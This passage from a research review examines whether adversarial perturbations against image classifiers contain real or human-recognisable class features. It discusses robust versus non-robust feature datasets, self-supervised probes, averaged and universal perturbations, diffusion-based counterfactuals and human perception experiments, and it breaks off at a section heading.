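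Crawford and colleagues explain this by entanglement, the overlap between robust and fragile features that Springer and colleagues had found. Suppose a robust network recognises a dog by combining many small patterns, each fragile on its own. An image rebuilt to match the combination will also contain the small patterns, and they will predict the label "dog". A new network with standard training can then rely on only a few of them. If this is right, the assumption that the optimization leaves other features alone is false.

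The linear example avoids this difficulty because its strong and weak features are separate coordinates, so one can remove the weak ones without changing the strong one. Strong and weak features may not be separable in a photograph. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset alone often can't force a network to use robust features, because the features also depend on how the network processes the image.

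### Networks that learn without labels

The results for the non-robust set replicated better. Its images look mislabelled to a person, but supervised classifiers trained on them reached 81.5% clean accuracy. Li and colleagues asked whether three *self-supervised* methods, which train a network on images without labels, could also use such images.

- In contrastive learning, the network learns to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly and different images differently.
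- Masked-image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images.

None of these produces a classifier. Li and colleagues therefore froze each trained network and fitted a linear classifier, called a probe, to its internal representation. Let $U(g,T)$ be the accuracy of the probe after training with method $T$ on images that contain only the features $g$, and let $U(T)$ be the accuracy after training on natural images. They measure usefulness across methods by the worst ratio:

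$$\min_{T}\ \frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)}$$

Dividing by $U(T)$ corrects for methods that perform poorly on all images. The table below gives the ratios from Li and colleagues. Natural images would have a ratio of 1 in every column by definition.

| Training images | Masked-image | Contrastive | Diffusion | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.896 | 0.791 | 0.831 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.307 | 0.433 | 0.512 | 0.914 |
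| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.691 | 0.775 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.134 | 0.074 | 0.141 | 0.645 |

On CIFAR-10, the non-robust set was slightly better than the robust one for supervised learning and much worse for the other learning methods. The difference was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method and are "essentially uninformative" for the others.

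That overstates the results. Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a ratio of 0.307 would amount to guessing only if masked-image modelling scored below 33% on natural images. Guessing gives 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, so a ratio of 0.074 would amount to guessing only if contrastive learning scored below 7% on natural images. The self-supervised networks probably kept some class information, though much less than the supervised ones.

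Li and colleagues also built non-robust sets from self-supervised networks. They made one from random noise using a contrastive network, and contrastive learning on it reached 60.0% accuracy. On the same images, supervised learning reached 18.7%, masked-image modelling 10.1% and diffusion 13.7%. So contrastive networks have fragile features of their own, which are of little use to a supervised classifier. The sets built from masked-image modelling and diffusion networks were much less useful, even to the method that produced them, with accuracies of 22.2% and 31.1% respectively.

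### Does a feature have to help every learner?

Li and colleagues argue against non-robust features partly by comparing them to backdoors, patterns that an attacker plants in training images so that a model associates them with a class. A backdoor pattern can be meaningless and still determine the model's answer, so they argue that usefulness for classification doesn't make a feature real. But the comparison fails because networks trained on non-robust sets do well on natural photographs, which contain no planted pattern. Arbitrary patterns couldn't explain the relabelling results for the same reason.

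The main experiment also has a design problem. Li and colleagues started from ordinary images and limited the changes in the non-robust set to an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5. To a person, the training images therefore look like normal photographs of ships, dogs and so on, with labels that don't match. A self-supervised network can learn a lot about ships from them. But the probe is trained on the same set, so it has to predict "dog" from the representation of an image that looks like a ship. It can only succeed if the network happened to preserve the faint changes.

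Nothing in the training encourages a network to keep track of a barely visible signal. A network can fill in the missing part of a ship without it, and contrastive learning teaches a network to ignore whatever its random alterations destroy. In the robust set, the visible object matches the label, so the probe's task is much easier. A low ratio may therefore mean that the network discarded the faint signal, not that the signal was unrelated to dogs. A faint but real sign of disease in an X-ray could fail the same test.

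Tests of whether attacks transfer between networks are better evidence, because they use networks trained on natural images. Li and colleagues attacked networks from all four methods, each with a linear classifier attached, and tested the adversarial examples on the others. Examples made for a supervised ResNet-50 often fooled two other supervised architectures but rarely fooled a contrastive network, even one that was also a ResNet-50. This suggests that the fragile features a network uses depend more on the learning method than on the architecture.

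Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between methods is not absolute. In a related experiment, attacks on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. But when they simplified the contrastive attack so that it only pushed an image's representation away from the original, accuracy fell to 33.2%. Some of the poor transfer therefore comes from the details of the attack.

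Whether to call the features real depends on what we want them to explain. Ilyas and colleagues wanted to explain why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples and why those examples transfer between classifiers. For that, the features only need to predict the labels of natural images and be learned by different classifiers. The experiments by Li and colleagues don't undermine this explanation, but they do count against the more ambitious claim that the perturbation captures something about cats that any good learner would pick up. The evidence supports the view that the data contain fragile features, which a network may or may not use depending on what it is trained to do.

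### Fragile cues that point to the wrong class

A feature can be useful on average and still mislead a classifier about a particular photograph. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for cases where this happens without an attacker. They ran a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 unmodified validation images and sorted the images by which network classified them correctly.

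| Standard network | Robust network | Name of the set | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Common | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Right | Wrong | Spurious | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Wrong | Right | Jammed | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Uninformative | 9,787 | 19.6% |

They attribute the jammed images to fragile cues that contradict the correct class and overwhelm the visible evidence. The robust network is less sensitive to such cues and classifies the image correctly. With 17 robust networks, including vision transformers, the share of jammed images ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

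To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail with a low-pass filter, which keeps only gradual changes in brightness and colour. The standard network's accuracy on the jammed images rose from 0% to 31.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy on the common images from 100% to 85.1%, and a stronger filter lowered accuracy on the spurious images from 100% to 23.7%. Zooming in on the centre of the image also raised accuracy on the jammed set and lowered it on the spurious set.

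These changes are weaker evidence than they seem. By definition, the standard network misclassifies every jammed image and correctly classifies every spurious one, so any change to the images that alters its answers can only raise accuracy on the jammed set and lower it on the spurious set. The 31.8% recovery does show that the network could often identify the correct class once the fine detail was removed. But more than two thirds of the jammed images remained wrong, and fine detail may not have caused those errors. It would help to know how large the jammed set is, and how much of it recovers, when both networks have standard training and differ only in their random starting weights.

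Another experiment combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse structure of a common one. The standard network gave the combined image the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of random pairs, though it should have done so often if the fine detail were misleading by itself. Zhang and colleagues infer that a misleading cue works only when its detail lines up with the structure of its own image. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that the coarse structure of the jammed image contributed to the original error.

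A useful feature only has to point to the right class on average, so "jammed" images, which a standard model gets wrong and a robust model gets right, don't contradict the claim that fragile features are useful. Even in the linear example, about 1.2% of natural inputs are jammed when the standard model is compared with the best robust model, while 14% are "spurious", meaning that the standard model gets them right and the robust model gets them wrong. On ImageNet, spurious images outnumber jammed ones by more than two to one. If fragile cues account for the disagreements, they help the standard network much more often than they hurt it.

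Which images are jammed depends heavily on the network. The overlap between the jammed sets of two different architectures (the images they share divided by all the images in either) was usually below 0.15. Unrelated sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.02, so there is some agreement, but that could be because some images are hard for any network. Cropping 2% from the edges of every image moved 738 of the 2,140 jammed images out of the set and 873 new ones in. Zhang and colleagues call this a paradox because the individual errors are easy to remove but their number hardly changes. It is less surprising if many of these images lie close to a decision boundary, where a tiny crop can change the answer from wrong to right or right to wrong.

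## Looking for recognisable class features inside perturbations

Almost all the evidence so far comes from training networks on perturbations rather than looking at them. A perturbation made against a standard network, when magnified until it is visible, usually looks like coloured static with no recognisable object in it. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, argued that the static hides shapes a person could recognise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to five attacks and three datasets in a follow-up, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*.

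### Averaging away the static

Menn and colleagues suggest two reasons why a single perturbation is hard to read. Attacks usually follow the network's gradient with respect to the pixels, which is noisy. A network can also classify an object from only part of it. If it recognises sharks mainly by the fin, for example, the attack only has to alter the fin, and a viewer would see at most a fin obscured by noise.

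If different networks have different noise and rely on different fragments, then averaging their perturbations for the same photograph should cancel the noise and put the fragments together. The researchers compute

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_i\big(x + N_{ij}\big)$$

where $V_i$ is the perturbation that the attack finds for network $i$, and $N_{ij}$ is a little random noise added to the photograph $x$ beforehand. The noise gives $n$ slightly different perturbations for each network, which helps when networks are scarce. With 270 ImageNet networks and ten noisy copies, each final perturbation is an average of 2,700. They did this for 200 photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, and kept four other networks for testing.

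Attackers normally clip the altered image so that every pixel value stays valid. If a pixel is already as bright as possible, clipping allows the perturbation only to darken it, which leaves the photograph's outline in the perturbation. The researchers therefore left the images unclipped, so that any recognisable features in the perturbation would have to come from the attack.

### Hiding the original class or adding the target

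In an untargeted attack, the average perturbation looks like a faint photographic negative of the object in the image. If the image shows a shark, adding the perturbation lowers the contrast of the features that identify the shark, which lowers the network's score for that class. Menn and colleagues call this *masking*. In a targeted attack, they also find *generation*, where the perturbation adds features of the target class.

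Masking gives the perturbation visible features of the natural class, with the sign reversed. Only generation would give it visible features of the adversarial class, which could explain why a network learns about cats from altered dogs.

The evidence for generation is much weaker. When the researchers averaged attacks that pushed a Siamese cat towards "tiger", the fur turned orange, the stripes became stronger and the eyes changed from blue to orange. A hen pushed towards "cock" got a larger, redder crest. They chose these pairs because the classes are closely related. With unrelated classes, such as a car and a snake, there are many ways to make one look more like the other, so different networks produce different features, which tend to cancel in the average. Averaged untargeted attacks on a handwritten "1" gave a little more evidence, as they contained a blurred "4" with one attack method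 and a clear "7" with another.

Attacking many networks together may avoid the cancellation, because the attacker looks for one change that works on all of them instead of averaging separate solutions. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that as the number of attacked networks grows, perturbations look more like their targets, which included cats, cars and ships. This evidence is more relevant to the adversarial label than masking is, but it relies on example images whose targets the reader already knows.

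### The recognition and attack tests

For the main recognition test, Menn and colleagues reversed the sign of the 200 averaged perturbations, rescaled them to the brightness and contrast of ordinary photographs, and divided them into four sets. Twelve people looked at each set and chose one of the 20 classes for every perturbation. With the highest and lowest scores in each set excluded, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

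The correct answer in this test was the class of the original photograph, so the 80.7% measures masking. It isn't evidence that people can see the class the network now predicts.

The researchers could not afford to test people on single-network perturbations, so they used VGG-16, one of the four networks they had kept back, to compare the two kinds. To measure how well the perturbations also fooled the test networks, they replaced each value in a perturbation with +0.02 or −0.02 according to its sign, which made all the perturbations equally large (about 5/255 per pixel value). The table covers three gradient-based attacks: BIM (closely related to PGD), the Carlini–Wagner attack, and DeepFool.

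| Measure | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 names the original class, one network's perturbation | 5.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| VGG-16 names the original class, averaged perturbation | 56.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Test networks' accuracy under one network's perturbation | 63.3% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Test networks' accuracy under the averaged perturbation | 13.2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

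The test networks scored 81.8% without any perturbation, and random changes of the same size made no real difference. The single-network figures exclude the ResNet-50 that the attack was made for, so they measure only transfer. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.0% under its own BIM perturbation and to 13.0% under the averaged one. Averaging therefore produces a perturbation that works on many networks but is weaker against any particular network than one made for it.

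The results on smaller images were similar, with one exception. For CIFAR-10 under BIM, test networks identified the original class from 63% of averaged perturbations and 9% of those from a single network. For handwritten digits under the Carlini–Wagner attack, however, single-network perturbations were as recognisable as averaged ones (46% and 44%), perhaps because perturbations of simple images contain less noise for averaging to remove.

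Menn and colleagues used hand-drawn outlines to split each perturbation into an object part and a background part. The object part alone cut accuracy from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, while the background part alone cut it to between 61% and 69%, although the background covers slightly more of the image. They treat everything inside the outline as a human-identifiable feature, which is a generous definition because it would include static. The test shows that changes to the object matter more than changes to its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the recognisable shape is what fools the network.

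### In each perturbation, or only in the average?

Menn and colleagues argue that averaging adds nothing new, because the average can still fool networks. Several controls support part of this. The shapes also appear, more faintly, when the researchers average over the 270 networks without adding noise to the photographs, so the noise doesn't create them. They also appear with two attacks that search by trial and error instead of using the gradient. Perturbations from different attacks on the same photograph become more alike after averaging, so the shared shape evidently doesn't depend on which attack is used. Within the object's outline, their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.13 and 0.31 for a single network and between 0.43 and 0.64 for the averages.

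But a shape can be easy to see in the average even if it is only a very small part of each perturbation. If every network's perturbation has length 1 and consists of a shared pattern of length 0.1 plus independent noise, the pattern accounts for 1% of the perturbation's squared length, which is far too little to see. Averaging over 270 networks divides the noise by about 16, to 0.06, and leaves the pattern at 0.1, so the pattern is now longer than the noise.

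The fragments make the matter even less clear. If one network's perturbation alters the fin and another's alters the tail, the average contains a whole shark that no single perturbation contains. Averaging adds no new parts, but the recognisable object comes from the collection of networks rather than from any one of them.

The attack test doesn't show how much the shared pattern contributes to an ordinary attack, because setting every value to ±0.02 magnifies the pattern. In the example above, the pattern would grow from a tenth of the perturbation's length to most of it. The shared pattern is enough to fool most networks at full strength, but at its natural strength inside one perturbation, it might cause much of the attack's effect or very little.

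This weakens Menn and colleagues' explanation of the relabelling results. They suggest that the perturbations contain human-identifiable features matching the adversarial labels, and that new networks learn from these. Those features would have to come from generation, but nearly all their measurements concern masking. The relabelled sets also paired dogs with trucks and birds with cats, and they say the visible features tend to cancel for pairs that differ this much. Each image in those sets also had only one perturbation from one network, and their test network recognised nothing in single perturbations of that kind.

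### Small parts of visible patterns

Springer and colleagues' entanglement hypothesis is that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns people use to recognise classes. This gives a reason to expect perturbations to contain fragments of those patterns.

The stricter version of their test on rebuilt images gave results only slightly above chance on CIFAR-10 but worked better on a nine-class subset of ImageNet. There the network scored 22% to 24% on images rebuilt from robust networks, about twice the 11% expected from guessing.

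They also predicted that adversarial examples made against slightly robust networks would transfer better. A large pattern has many small parts, and any of them may be enough to identify the class, so two standard networks could learn different parts of the same dog. An attack on one network would then change parts that the other doesn't use. A network with slight adversarial training can't depend on such small parts, so an attacker has to change more of the pattern to fool it, and the change is more likely to include something the other network uses.

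Springer and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with different adversarial-training budgets and attacked each one with perturbations of $\ell_2$ norm up to 2. They then tested the resulting adversarial examples on standard networks with other architectures. A little robustness in the attacked network helped untargeted attacks transfer slightly better, and it helped targeted attacks much more. Targeted examples made against a standard network rarely led other networks to predict the target class, while those made against a network trained with a budget of only 1/16 often did. The advantage shrank with larger training budgets. The researchers think very robust networks ignore some features that standard networks rely on.

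A standard ResNet-50 scored 58.3% on test images rebuilt from another standard network's features, but 79.9% on images rebuilt from the features of a slightly robust network, trained with a budget of 1/16. Slightly robust networks therefore seem to have features that more networks share.

These results fit the hypothesis, but we would also expect them if slight adversarial training mainly removed noise from the gradient. The attack would then use whatever signals networks share, which could be parts of dogs or artefacts of the dataset. Better transfer shows that networks share these signals, but only the rebuilt-image tests connect them with the features of robust networks.

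### One perturbation for every image

An attacker can use many photographs to make a *universal* perturbation, a single pattern that fools one network when added to most images. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared such patterns with ordinary perturbations, which an attacker makes for just one image.

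Their method uses the scores a network gives ImageNet's 1,000 classes before it converts them into probabilities. They feed the network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, then calculate the correlation between the scores for the sum and the scores for each part. The part with the higher correlation contributes more to the network's response. To check the method, they added together 1,000 pairs of photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time.

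When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to an image, the network's scores for the sum resembled its scores for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with its scores for the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation acts as a feature and that images behave like noise to it, the reverse of the usual description. An ordinary targeted perturbation, by itself, affected the network much as random noise would, and the scores for the sum still resembled those for the image, even though the predicted class had changed. They infer that an ordinary perturbation forms features of the target class only in combination with its own image.

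If an ordinary perturbation works only together with its photograph, looking at it alone is a poor test of what it contains. The networks in the relabelling experiments always saw perturbations combined with photographs, so they could have learned from features of the combination that neither a person nor a network would recognise in the perturbation alone.

It also explains why the two ways of combining perturbations reveal different things. Averaging over networks keeps the photograph fixed, so a negative of the object in it remains. A universal perturbation has to work on every photograph, so it loses whatever depends on a particular one and keeps what concerns the target. Zhang and colleagues report that their perturbations, on closer inspection, contain patterns like sea lions. The information about sea lions must have come from the network, not from the photographs used to make the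 perturbations. For GoogLeNet, one of the five networks they attacked, universal perturbations sent 59% to 60% of ImageNet test images to the target class, whether they were made with ImageNet or any of three other photograph collections.

Visible content of this kind doesn't seem to be very useful to other networks. A universal perturbation made for VGG-16 led that network to predict "sea lion" for 82.9% of images. The rate was 13.7% for its close relative VGG-19 and at most 0.03% for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The perturbation still caused many other errors in those three networks, so it transferred as an untargeted attack. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) tests the question more directly and reaches a similar conclusion. Targeted universal perturbations were closer to human perception than ordinary ones in two respects, semantic locality and spatial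 invariance. But although they looked more like the target class, they contained a much weaker signal about it for other networks to learn from.

### Small changes that alter the visible class

In the examples so far, the altered dog still looks like a dog. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) looked for small changes that would turn the dog into something a person would call a cat. They call the results counterfactual examples.

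They used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and which they had trained to produce any requested class. At each step, they added a pull back towards the original photograph $x$. The method samples images $x'$ approximately in proportion to

$$p(x' \mid \text{cat})\cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\|x'-x\|_1\right)$$

The left-hand factor is large for images that look like cats, and the right-hand factor for images close to the original dog. The parameter $\sigma$, set to 0.2, controls how far the result may move from the original. Because the penalty is on the sum of absolute changes, it favours altering only a few pixels. The method uses no classifier, so it can't simply exploit a classifier's weaknesses.

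The researchers made 200,000 of these images from 10,000 training photographs for each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Standard networks usually predicted the new class. Adversarially trained networks did badly on these images, and the larger their training budget, the more often they predicted the original class. They also had more trouble with ordinary training photographs that had a counterfactual example nearby. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the counterfactual examples accounted for 39% of the variation in a robust network's confidence. Yeats and colleagues conclude that non-robust and semantic features overlap significantly, contrary to the common view that people can't interpret non-robust features. A robust network has to ignore some changes that people would consider meaningful.

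The strength of this evidence depends on whether people would see the new class in the images. The researchers measured quality by how often a standard network predicted the new class, but a standard network also predicts the new class for an ordinary adversarial example that still looks like a dog. Using a diffusion model reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. When the researchers inspected the house-number images by eye, they found that the method had failed in some cases. A test with people would be much more convincing.

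The size of the changes also matters, because with a large enough budget even clearly visible parts of the animal count as non-robust. Yeats and colleagues trained robust CIFAR-10 networks with $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 2, which reduced clean accuracy from 93.1% to 58.4% at the largest budget. Many of the counterfactual house numbers were at a distance of about 1 from the originals, while the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10 used a budget of 0.5. So the overlap is real for large budgets, almost by definition, but the study doesn't establish that the perturbations in the relabelling experiments had visible content.

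If a perturbation turns a "3" into an "8", the natural label is wrong for training. On house numbers, adversarial training collapsed at budgets of 0.5 and above. A budget of 0.5 is half the typical distance to a counterfactual example, and the researchers suspect that the perturbed images no longer had a clear class.

### Why robust networks give recognisable perturbations

Perturbations made against adversarially trained networks show recognisable class features without averaging. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that large ones often look like the target class. If an attacker starts with a picture of a bird, targets "ship" and gradually allows larger changes, the image made against a robust network slowly turns into a ship, while the one made against a standard network still looks like a noisy bird.

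Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, asked what property of the network causes this. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately $\delta\cdot\nabla_x L$, and the worst perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ raises it by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$. Adversarial training therefore does roughly the same as minimizing

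$$L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_1$$

The left-hand term places the boundary between the classes, as standard training does. The other term penalises large gradients, so the network's output changes more gradually as the pixels change. Helland and VanHoudnos propose that the two terms together are enough to make perturbations recognisable.

They trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 in several ways. They then ran a 2,048-step targeted attack on each network, starting from random noise and with no limit on the perturbation size, and compared the resulting images.

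| Training | Robustness | Perturbations towards a target class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Mostly unrecognisable |
| Defensive distillation (smoothing alone) | None | Some patterns, rarely enough to name the class |
| Gradient penalties | Intermediate | Recognisable parts, such as tyres, antlers or a mast |
| Adversarial training, one-step or PGD | High | Often recognisable as a whole object |
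| TRADES, moderate smoothing | Highest | Recognisable, but less so than with PGD |
| TRADES, extreme smoothing | Always answers "ship" | Unrecognisable |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that weights accuracy and smoothness separately. When the weight on smoothness was very large, the network made the same prediction for every image, so its gradients were unrelated to any class.

More robust networks did not always have more recognisable perturbations in these results. The most robust useful network had less recognisable perturbations than two less robust ones, and distillation made perturbations slightly more recognisable without giving any protection. Still, every network with clearly recognisable perturbations was at least partly robust, so the experiment can't show that smoothness would be enough without robustness. The researchers also compared the pictures only by eye, and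 they knew the targets.

The work on standard networks suggests that robustness isn't strictly necessary, since universal perturbations and averages over many networks can be recognisable even when none of the attacked networks is robust. Like adversarial training, these methods suppress erratic detail. Menn and colleagues illustrate the connection with a small example. If two pixels always have the same value, a linear classifier gives the same output with weights of 1 and 0 as with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Penalising the length of the gradient favours the even split, because its gradient has a length of 0.71 instead of 1. A smoother network would therefore spread its gradient over a whole object, where a standard one might pick out scattered pixels.

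In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) get meaningful changes from any classifier, robust or not, by passing the attack through a diffusion model that filters out unnatural detail. The method helps explain a classifier's decisions, but its results are weak evidence of what the original perturbation contained, because the diffusion model has learned what cats look like and may add cat features that the perturbation lacked.

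The recognisable pictures from robust networks don't explain the relabelling results either. Helland and VanHoudnos let the attack redraw the whole image, while the relabelling experiments allowed only small changes. Ilyas and colleagues found that, within that limit, new networks learn much less from perturbations made against a robust network than from those made against a standard one.

Even a recognisable perturbation may include things that aren't part of the class object. Helland and VanHoudnos noticed that attacks aimed at "horse" often produced a rider as well, and about a fifth of the horses in CIFAR-10's training photographs have one. The rider is recognisable and helps to predict "horse" on this dataset, but it isn't part of a horse.

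## What people perceive in adversarial images

People still call a photograph of a dog a dog after an attack has altered it slightly to push a network's classification towards "cat". That answer doesn't reveal whether they can also see a trace of a cat, so researchers need tests in which the obvious dog doesn't determine the answer. Some leave "dog" off the list of answers. Others show the picture so briefly that people make mistakes, or show two altered versions of one photograph and ask which looks more like a cat. How much people seem to see depends heavily on the choice of test, as well as on the size of the perturbation and the network used to generate it.

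### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people for *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine sometimes labels pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels it had chosen.

Five of the experiments used *fooling images*, which are abstract patterns or coloured static that a search program evolved until a network classified them as, for example, a bagel or a robin. The other three used altered versions of recognisable things: handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a new surface texture, such as an orange that a network classifies as a power drill.

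The table gives two measures of agreement with the network. Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of people who agreed with it more often than chance. The average agreement comes mostly from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Images | Possible answers | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
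| 48 patterns | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Same patterns | Network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Same patterns | All 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Same patterns, asking "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Coloured static | Eight images for each label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits | The nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
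| Photographs with a noise patch | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Rendered objects | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

In the two experiments with 48 labels, people counted as agreeing with the network if they matched it on at least two of the 48 patterns, and half of those with exactly one match counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people guessing blindfolded would pass this test. But none of the 335 people in these experiments matched the network on half the patterns or more.

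Both measures are accurate. The high share of people who scored above chance shows that the effect doesn't come from a few unusual observers. But only the average shows how often people could match an image to the network's label, which was not very often for most of these images.

### How the alternatives and images change the result

Even people's average agreement with the network depends on the other labels offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed 200 people ten of the patterns and asked them to choose one of four labels for each. For half the participants, the three labels besides the network's were random. For the rest, they were similar-looking things. For example, one pattern was a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, out of 1,000 classes, with over 99% confidence. The similar-looking alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across the ten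 patterns, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar, where guessing would give 25%.

People evidently noticed something orange and curved and eliminated the labels that didn't fit. They were using visible information, but it only narrowed the answer to a group of classes. Zhou and Firestone had used the network's second choice as a harder alternative, but that may not be the label people find most tempting.

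The choice of images matters as much. Dujmović and colleagues had one group of people pick the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each of the same ten classes. A second group then chose labels for the selected images. They agreed with the network's labels well above chance for the most convincing images and below chance for the least convincing, although the network was equally confident about both.

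They also made images by starting from random noise and following a network's gradient until it classified the image as the target class with over 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images at a time and chose the one that contained the target. They did no better than chance overall, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image. Performance had been better on Zhou and Firestone's static images, but those came from an evolutionary search, and on close inspection many seem to contain a small object near the centre.

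In a final experiment, at least nine out of ten networks gave each image the same label, but people still agreed with the networks less often than chance when the alternative labels were tempting. The design partly explains this result, because the tempting labels were based on names that other people had suggested for the same images, and one of the researchers had already removed images that looked like real examples of their class. Still, if people had recognised a penguin, they should have chosen "penguin" whatever the other labels were.

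The two groups disagree less about recognition than one would expect from their papers' titles. Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that their participants truly recognised most of the images. They compared the effect to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. They also doubted that anyone could see the gibbon in an example from Goodfellow and colleagues, where a tiny perturbation makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. They suggested that the limits of human eyesight may explain this, and that people and networks might still use similar features to recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because the same method produces some images that people can interpret and others that they can't. Whatever the explanation, the panda image has no visible gibbon content if nobody can see a gibbon in it.

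### A glimpse of an altered photograph

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments closer to the dog-and-cat case. The researchers altered photographs from three pairs of familiar classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each of the 38 participants saw a photograph for about 63 milliseconds, then saw flashes of a high-contrast pattern to interrupt visual processing, and pressed one of two buttons to name the class.

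The researchers designed the perturbations to be as likely as possible to affect people. They attacked ten networks together, each with an added layer that blurred the picture toward its edges, roughly as the eye does, and kept only images that fooled all ten. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the largest that Fowl and colleagues used for their poisons. People could see that something had changed, but with unlimited time they would generally still name the original class.

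As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept its size and texture but almost completely removed its effect on networks. In 61 of 91 comparisons (one for each participant and pair of classes), people were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later analyzed this experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points.

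People could make more errors without seeing the other class. A perturbation designed for a particular photograph of a dog might cover the features that identify the dog, while a flipped one would miss them. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated the cat-and-dog test with no time limit. People still made more errors with the real perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%), so the researchers accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original effect.

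Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem in another condition, where they showed people, for instance, an airplane altered towards "dog" and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers. Hiding parts of the airplane would give people no reason to prefer either animal, but they chose the attacker's target significantly more than half the time in all three pairs of classes. The perturbations were even larger here, up to 40 brightness steps. The bias was clear when people answered quickly and not statistically significant when they answered slowly. This is good evidence that a large perturbation can carry class information that affects human judgment, at least at a glance.

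### Comparing two versions without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. In each trial, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose which looked more like a given class. Both versions contained the same original object, so people could not use it to choose between them. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

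- In one experiment, both images showed, for example, a cat. The attack had made one more cat-like to the networks and the other less so. People favoured the version that the networks favoured by 3 to 5 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.
- Another compared a perturbation towards a different class with the same perturbation flipped left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points.
- In the last, the attack pushed one copy of a photograph towards one wrong class and the other copy towards another, such as "cat" and "truck". People had to say which looked more like a cat, or in other blocks of trials which looked more like a truck. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

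The first result could come from sharpening or blurring the cat. The second could come from one image looking more distorted than the other, although a further control provided evidence against this explanation. The cat-and-truck comparison is the most informative because people's answers about the same two images changed with the question, which a general preference for the clearer or more distorted image can't explain.

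But the experiment doesn't show that people saw anything as specific as a cat. Each of its four pairs of classes combined an animal with a man-made object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock. A slightly furrier texture or a few straighter edges might be enough to influence people's choices. A related experiment suggests that edges matter. People preferred perturbations from networks based on self-attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image, to those from convolutional networks. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated (0.16) with the difference in edge strength.

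### Why a small bias is not recognition

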